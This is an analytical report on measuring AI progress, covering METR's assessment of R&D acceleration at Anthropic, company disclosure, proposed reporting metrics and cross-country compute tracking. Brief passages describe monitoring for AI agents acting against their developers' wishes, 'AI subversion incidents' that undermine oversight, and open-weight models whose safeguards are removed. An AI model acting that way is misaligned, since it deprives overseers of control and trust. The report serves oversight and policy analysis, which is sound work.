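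This argument is strong on the direction of change but weaker on its speed, because the measures tend to concentrate on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found clear acceleration in three, all of which concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and models improved on it at a steady rate. It has only about a year of data from before the acceleration seen in the other three, so any acceleration on WeirdML could be too small to detect. Alternatively, models may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies train them for. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR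 raised the same concern about its November findings at Anthropic, noting that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement.

The measures are also unreliable for detecting a new acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which AI suddenly began to improve twice as fast, and under realistic conditions their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. An official could reasonably use such a signal to order a closer look, but not to conclude that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

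### Abilities without a good measure

These measures leave out some important abilities, including very high reliability. A bank that lets an agent make payments needs to know whether the agent fails once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand. The METR researcher who wrote about the method's limits estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. A model whose true success rate is 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect run would barely suggest that a model's true rate is above 99%. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

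The measures also largely miss messy work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while by their estimate writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models' success rate fell by about eight percentage points with each extra point. Models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that they will get better at real work too. But nobody has shown that the trend holds for tasks twice as messy as any in the set.

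Projects that last for months are harder still to measure, because people rarely do them alone. None of METR's tasks require a model to talk with a colleague, ask a manager for advice or learn halfway through that the goal has changed. Even if a future model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year job by itself or only with regular guidance. Lee adds that people often disagree about whether such work was done well, and a scoring program can't resolve those disagreements.

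Evaluators could measure some other abilities but seldom do. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, and a METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Those figures are now old. A breakthrough in either area might hardly affect an index made up mostly of tests of mathematics and coding.

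## What outsiders can see of work inside AI companies

Evaluators can test a model only if its developer gives them access. AI companies use their strongest models in their own work first, and everyone else gets them months later or not at all. In early November 2026, Anthropic had three recent models it had not released. The first had finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

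People who followed only Anthropic's public models were therefore at least three months behind the company. The delay matters more when progress speeds up, because three months at double the usual pace bring six months of ordinary progress. Public models also don't show how much AI is helping to build the next models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies could automate a large part of AI research and development (R&D) without anyone outside seeing it.

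### How news gets out

| Channel | What outsiders learn | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Test results, risk assessments and selected measures of progress | The company |
| Invited reviewers | A judgment based on data and interviews that the public doesn't see | The company decides on access and may be able to remove text; the reviewer decides on the judgment |
| Leaks and press reports | Decisions or models that the company hasn't announced | The source and the journalist |
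| Staff who speak out | How people with inside knowledge see the situation | The employee, within any duty of confidentiality |

A company's report may rest on evidence that its readers can't examine. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that covered the risks of automating its research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company had not released. METR had seen some of this material through other work. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

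Reviewers can see more, and companies do not always censor them heavily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote as they worked. METR said that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except those it noted in the report. The report examined whether agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A study of how quickly a company is improving its models would come much closer to its trade secrets.

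Leaks are useful because the company doesn't choose what they reveal, but they come irregularly and usually without the underlying data. The public learned from a newspaper in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A report like that can prompt questions, but it doesn't let anyone measure the model.

Warnings from staff are also hard to check, because outsiders can't see the evidence behind them. Even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration until it saw Anthropic's data. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that insiders had been warning of rapid progress for so long that METR's findings in November should not have surprised anyone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is unfair to the people who were surprised, because they had not seen the evidence.

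### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside account of research at an AI company is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from accelerating further.

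Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of its training efficiency, figures for compute and staffing, counts of code, and the amount it spent on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialized in measuring the acceleration met with METR often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

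METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. There are several related estimates, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including its newest internal models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
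| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its technical report on the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 times |

METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Those numbers reflect the researchers' judgment of all the evidence, though some accounts present them as a confidence interval. The statistical interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the trend in benchmark scores and can't account for the possibility that the benchmarks themselves are misleading.

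METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku report's 1.7 because METR had data on newer, unreleased models. From public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that it considered this figure very uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, a company moving at twice its old rate would still move at 1.2 times that rate without AI's help. AI would have added 24% to the old rate if the company were moving at 1.3 times that rate, and 160% if it were moving at 3 times that rate.

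Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

Even accurate answers would not mean that Anthropic was moving 12 times as fast. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the project still takes 54% of its original time, so it is less than twice as fast. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and that people still directed the research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

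The comparison with past progress is another weakness. METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. For example, if the company's normal rate were 25% higher than METR measured, a 1.9-fold increase would become about 1.5-fold. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated what models could do in the real world.

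METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This was one of its less secure findings, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information. Even so, this finding would matter most to a government, because it bears on whether the current pace will last. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible limits.

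### What the public could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say which findings depended on the redacted material.

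This is better than a redaction that nobody knows about, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR itself said they had to do so more than was ideal. The problem is worse than a missing table of data because researchers at both organizations thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR's team also disagreed about it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Readers know that most of the team settled on a doubling, but can't tell whether the others had the better argument.

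METR's second report that day allows a rare comparison between what a company told the public and what it knew. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Someone who read only the public risk report could have judged the current danger correctly without knowing that the models might have crossed that threshold.

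Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on safety as well as commercial grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the downsides.

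Some people doubt that METR is independent enough to be relied on in this way. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them for evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic also invited this assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its technology was improving quickly.

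METR criticized Anthropic's February report and found the August one misleadingly mild, which partly answers doubts about its independence. Its dependence on access is a more serious concern, because a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite METR back, and METR cannot do this work without an invitation. Nothing published suggests that this dependence affected its conclusions. Having a second reviewer examine the same evidence would be a better test of that than relying on METR's assurances or its critics' suspicions.

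### Why OpenAI got a different answer

OpenAI reported in mid-November 2026 that its rate of progress had increased only slightly, despite its staff's heavy use of AI. The two companies therefore differ more in what AI seems to have achieved for them than in how much they use it.

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic really has sped up more than other developers. It may use AI more effectively, or its AI may have improved most at the kind of work its researchers needed. The figure of 1.4 times for all developers' models is consistent with this, because it suggests that others had accelerated less. But that figure would be too low if it left out other companies' best models because they were still internal.

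The two companies could also be improving at the same pace today. Suppose each now gains 20 points a year on the same index. If one used to gain 10 and the other 17, the first has doubled its pace and the second has sped up by 18%. METR considered it possible that Anthropic's earlier rate was unusually low. OpenAI made an early advance with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that such models drove the earlier acceleration across the industry, so OpenAI may be comparing itself with a period when it was already improving quickly.

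Timing may also have affected the results. Anthropic's figure rose when METR included models that had finished training only weeks before. OpenAI paused some of its training during 2026, which could have lowered its measured progress even if AI was making its researchers faster. The mix of tests can also change the result, as it does for public models.

Another difference is that OpenAI examined itself, while METR was an outsider, though it used Anthropic's data and index. If both companies gave an outside team their scores on the same tests, including scores for internal models and the date each model finished training, the team could calculate both rates over the same months. That would show whether the disagreement was about the present pace or the past.

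### What companies publish about their own automation

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its R&D that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

That seems to conflict with what Anthropic's staff told METR, but both could be true if AI leads a quarter of the work without leading the most important parts. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An index that counts a routine test and a major discovery as one task each would not show which kind of work AI led. Anthropic has also noted that it used its own models to rate the work. A change in the rating model could move the index even if the work stayed the same.

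People have already used the index to make forecasts. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the company could be close to full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in March and 26% in August reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two values passes 50% around October 2026 and 95% in February 2027. Neither calculation shows whether the last few tasks will be much harder than the first.

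Outsiders can still learn something from a single published figure. Anthropic disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the amount of research each person was doing. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

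A simple model shows how such an estimate works. Let *k* be the growth in useful code and *s* the importance of coding relative to everything else in research. If the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of

*k*ˢ

If the amount of code grows eightfold and *s* is one third, output doubles. But if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output has grown by a factor of about 1.6. Outsiders can calculate output under each assumption, but only the company can measure how many extra lines its AI writes.

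The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and the companies included. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Customers welcome a high score, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone track the frontier, since IBM doesn't build the most capable models and the index mainly covers models that companies already offer to others.

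In early November, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and say where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments that tie safety measures to what its models can do. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed that policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration". The company's answer will be useful if it explains any disagreement with her, because merely stating that it has not crossed the threshold would repeat the problem of the February report.

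### What companies could report

Companies currently choose their own measures, so their figures are hard to compare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures that companies, governments and independent groups could share. Some measure how far automation has gone, and others measure whether people still understand and control the research. The table lists some of them.

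| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect or receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Whether progress continues with fewer people | Companies; outsiders could estimate it from public sources |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to training, experiments and running AI researchers | Companies; governments in confidence; outsiders could estimate it |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Companies; governments in confidence |
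| Researchers' use of time | Whether people are doing research, directing AI or checking its work | Companies, with tracking software from independent groups |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the choices that matter most | Companies; governments in confidence |
| AI subversion incidents | Whether AI systems try to undermine the research or its oversight | Companies; governments in confidence |
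| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors human checks missed | Companies |
| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems can do without asking | Companies |

The researchers also want companies to compare AI's effect on safety research with its effect on research that makes models more capable. Companies could do this with tests, staff surveys or trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Safety research may speed up less, because improvements in a model's safety are harder to measure than improvements in its mathematics. A company could then double its overall pace of research and still fall behind on safety.

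No single metric is enough to show whether AI is automating a company's research. Headcount might fall because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is short of money. Automation is the more likely explanation if spending on compute also rises and staff spend more of their time checking AI's work.

The oversight metrics are meant to detect what the researchers call an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company makes 1,000 important changes a month and has time to review 900. If AI raises the number of changes to 3,000 and the company doubles its review capacity to 1,800, the number of unreviewed changes rises from 100 to 1,200, even though the company could truthfully report that it was reviewing twice as much as before.

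In a September 2026 paper, Chan, Winter and others call for standard reporting. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists, and people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure, and that voluntary reports are incomplete and uneven. They suggest that companies report to governments and independent auditors on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they oversee internal systems, and any incidents involving those systems.

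They argue, in part, that only company data can show whether automation would make progress accelerate without further human effort. The answer depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. As AI improves, it adds research labor, but further improvements become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra labor more than makes up for the added difficulty and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is below 1, progress gradually fades.

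The paper cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI could do all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months. But if *r* were 0.9, progress would slow even with full automation. The available estimates rest on limited historical data, and a better one needs figures on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labor.

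This is a strong argument for reporting, though better data might not settle the question in time. *r* could change as AI takes over different tasks, and experiments may need more compute as models grow. Companies could also interpret the same metric differently. One might count a task as automated when AI produces the first draft, and another only when nobody has corrected the output. So an auditor would have to check samples of the work as well as the reported totals.

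### How much secrecy is justified

McCandlish's argument for secrecy is strongest for methods. If Anthropic disclosed that one way of using AI had halved the time for a certain kind of experiment, competitors could copy it within weeks. If it reported only the size of a large efficiency gain in one part of training, rivals would still know where to look, even without an explanation of how the company made the gain.

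The argument is much weaker for results such as the overall pace, the number of internal models, how far those models are ahead of public ones, or how often AI systems evade controls. Anthropic itself has published an automation index and allowed METR to publish the figure of 1.9 times. Such disclosures may encourage competitors to hurry, but don't show them how to go faster. The disclosures also give governments a reason to prepare.

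Industry averages could protect companies' figures only partly, because so few companies build frontier models. If three companies have an average automation share of 40%, the one that reported 30% knows that its two rivals average 45%. Confidential reports to a government or an auditor avoid this problem if the recipient can keep them secure. A government could also publish the details after a delay, when they would be less useful to rivals but would still let researchers check whether earlier judgments were sound.

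The most useful way to check METR's findings would be to let a second team read the full report and the evidence behind it. This would show whether people outside METR draw the same conclusions, though the evidence would remain private. thezvi goes further and supports a congressional subpoena of Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows about its acceleration. Members of Congress could then read the report without Anthropic's consent, though the risk of a leak would grow with the number of readers.

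Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, which could make access more regular. McCandlish said this commitment was separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier, but he thought the assessment showed why such evaluators were a good idea. An evaluator present all year could learn of a new model while it was still in training, and would be better placed than a team that visits once to notice a change in the company's pace.

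The terms of evaluators' access will matter as much as its length. If a company chooses its evaluators, can dismiss them and can remove what they write, the evaluators will depend on the company much as METR did. They would be more independent if someone else appointed them and they could report urgent concerns to a government without the company's permission. METR's changing view of what might limit Anthropic's progress suggests that longer access would make evaluators better informed, but the public would benefit much less if the company could still withhold most of the evidence.

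## How AI development is followed across countries

Outside evaluators may soon work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the US and China can't expect to send inspectors into each other's companies. Officials following AI in another country mostly use evidence they can collect without its help. Chips and buildings are fairly easy to see, but working out what a country's AI can do from them takes a good deal of guesswork.

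| Signal | What outsiders observe | What they infer | How wrong they can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and export records | Company revenue, customs entries, smuggling cases | How much compute a country has | The likely range for smuggled chips spans more than a factor of five |
| Data centers | Buildings, cooling equipment, permits, new demand on the grid | Electrical power, and from that compute | Usually within a factor of 1.4 for power, more for compute |
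| Papers | Methods, authors and sometimes the compute used | What a laboratory knows how to do | Unknown, since a laboratory can publish late or never |
| Released models | Test scores | How far one country trails another | Several months, if the best models are internal |
| Hiring | Job advertisements and researchers' moves | New projects and their size | Unknown, since companies can move staff internally |
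| Official registers | Names of approved services and their providers | Which companies serve the public | Internal models are missing altogether |

China has an unusually informative public register of generative AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the list, which had 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. The list shows which companies have permission to operate, but many of the services are far less advanced than the leading models. The rules also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a very capable internal model does not have to be listed.

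Observers learn the most from papers and hiring when either changes suddenly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. A similar silence in AI would be weaker evidence, because companies already withhold methods for commercial reasons. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a government might struggle to recruit top AI researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing, because so few people can advance the frontier. Hiring is less likely to expose a secret project inside an existing company, whose researchers wouldn't have to change jobs.

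### From a building's power to its compute

AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images and uses features such as the number and size of their fans to estimate how much heat each can remove. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

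At a Google building in Omaha, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another, so the method first gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

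Here the overhead covers the other computing equipment. Epoch sets it at 1.74 for most servers that don't use Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies these methods, along with company disclosures, to a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Images showed land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025, colored smears on some of the first building's fans indicated they were spinning. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above that building but not above its neighbor, where a crane was still standing. By August, three buildings appeared to be running, and Epoch estimated the site's IT power at 170 MW.

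Dividing 170 MW by 1.74 gives about 98 MW for the chips. Epoch thinks they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and that together they match the peak performance of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing chips. If the analysts had assumed that the buildings contained H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the same formula would have given about 140,000 H100s.

Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger means between 121 and 238 MW. It also assumes that about 76% of the server racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole surrounding development zone. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

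| Assumption | Compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate | 81,000 |
| Power is lower by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 |
| Power is higher by a factor of 1.4 | 113,000 |
| Half the racks are in use | 53,000 |
| All the racks are in use | 107,000 |

This range is wide, but it is good enough for comparing Horinger with the largest American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. If Horinger had 113,000 H100-equivalents, it would still have only about 10% of Colossus 2's capacity.

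Images don't show what the chips are for. TechNode (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users rather than for training. The information came from unnamed people who knew of the plan. Someone who saw only the finished building might easily assume that DeepSeek was training a very large model there.

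### Smuggled and rented chips

Customs records give a broader picture than individual buildings. Epoch AI used them, along with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share at 75% and China's at 15%. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one covered only large systems, but the difference matters much more for estimating China's compute than America's.

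Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also reveal what one of them has missed. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries can record the same goods differently for innocent reasons, so the mismatch warrants investigation but doesn't prove smuggling by itself.

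Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000, but some of those chips may never have reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has established where the other roughly 50,000 are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

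The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody detects. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. It would be 600,000 if they found 25%, and 1.5 million if they found 10%. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch also made an estimate based on sales inside China, multiplying the estimated number of gray-market sellers by the volume each one handles. That gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from cases of chips leaving legitimate channels. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates rely heavily on journalists, who may have missed the same well-hidden deals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its findings from six months of government records almost certainly understate the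 number of diverted chips.

Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which US rules generally permit and Epoch's smuggling figures don't include. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. No chip had to enter China, and a satellite image of the data center would not have shown who was using it.

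ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how two analysts tried to include this rented compute in a total for China. One added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, who had not seen that result, estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork and warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

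### Better algorithms and copied models

Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 81,000 H100-equivalents this year would need 27,000 next year at the slow end and 1,350 at the fast end. Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites, which would each attract less attention than Horinger.

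Copies of a finished model are even harder to track. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and no one could detect this from customs records, buildings or official filings. The developer may know how many people downloaded the original but not what they did with it. Evaluators can modify the model themselves to estimate what altered copies could do, but they won't learn who has one.

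### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Evaluators can test released models directly, which avoids many of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight and Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, but it measured only cybersecurity tasks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between countries overlaps with the gap between open and closed models.

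*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead rates China and a group of countries it calls the G7+ as at parity in AI models. A company choosing a chatbot could reasonably treat a four-month lag as parity, but for an official worried about cyberattacks, four months might be the time available to repair vulnerable software before a model that can exploit it becomes free to download.

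The lag in released models may be quite different from the lag in what companies have built. Suppose that Chinese companies release a model *L* months after an American model of equal ability, that the American company waited *u* months to release its model once it was finished, and that the Chinese company waited *c* months. The lag between the dates on which they finished the models is then

*L* + *u* − *c*

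With *L* at four months, *u* at three and *c* at one, the real lag is six months. If the Chinese company had waited seven months, the two companies would have finished at the same time. Anthropic had held one model back for at least three months by November 2026, but outsiders know much less about how long Chinese companies wait.

The lag also depends on how the follower caught up. A developer can train a model partly on the answers of a rival's public model, which is easier than making the original advance. If Chinese companies rely on this method, keeping American models internal for longer would slow them down. If they don't, the delay would only make China look closer than it is.

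### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Specialists had months of warning. DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war in China in May 2024. In November the company let the public try a preview of R1, and in December it published a detailed paper on V3, the model it built R1 on. The paper included the figure that later alarmed investors, a training cost for V3 of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour.

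Many people mistook $5.6 million for DeepSeek's full cost of catching up with OpenAI. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also didn't cover the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Officials and investors could have learned this in December from someone who had read the report, but they lacked a reliable way to hear from specialists, which a better count of DeepSeek's chips would not have given them.

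The fall in Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of R1's importance. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but Nvidia's sales kept growing. The specialists' warning would therefore have been most useful if it had also explained what R1 did not change.

### Rivals who were further behind than they seemed

Governments have also overestimated their rivals. In 1939, scientists who had fled Europe had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany still had the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and it controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Their fear helped persuade the United States to start its own bomb project. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

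The Allies were right about Germany's scientists and uranium but did not know that its army had chosen not to try to build an atomic bomb. They obtained clear evidence of this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos studied captured papers in Strasbourg. Someone who judges a country's AI by its chips can make the same mistake, since a government or company may have enough compute for a huge training run and use it for something else.

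Satellites can show that a country lacks large data centers, but not how good its algorithms are or whether it has copied someone else's model. Soviet long-range missiles were easier to count because they needed large, visible launch sites at the time. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. After satellites photographed the likely sites, an official estimate in September 1961 put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25.

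In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that if the US government took over AGI development, the project should include a body to track adversaries' progress. That body would need to be as willing to report that a rival was behind as that it was ahead. Even then, its findings might not change the policy, just as the American atomic bomb project continued after the Alsos mission found that Germany was far behind.

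### Countries and languages with little coverage

Most public trackers cover the United States best. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data-center database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. In many other countries, analysts have only images and company statements. Epoch includes smaller sites abroad to make the coverage more balanced, but sites under 100 MW are still easy to miss.

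China is the second most closely watched country, but information about its AI development still has large gaps. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treated figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

Other governments would struggle to fill the gaps themselves. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model, which it sells to companies.

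Language differences also make AI development harder to follow across countries. When Hugging Face staff looked for the hardware behind leading models, they found no information for at least 40% of them, and some of the information existed only in Chinese. Chinese announcements have many foreign readers, but a developer who publishes only in Korean, Arabic or Vietnamese may get much less attention from the English-speaking groups that run most of the well-known trackers. Counts that use citations to decide which models are notable also favor work that researchers abroad can read. A country with no entries in a database may therefore have little AI development, or it may have some that nobody has looked for.

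### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Governments can also share information directly with each other. In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

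On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It is therefore unclear which decisions the agreement covers or how either country could check the other's compliance.

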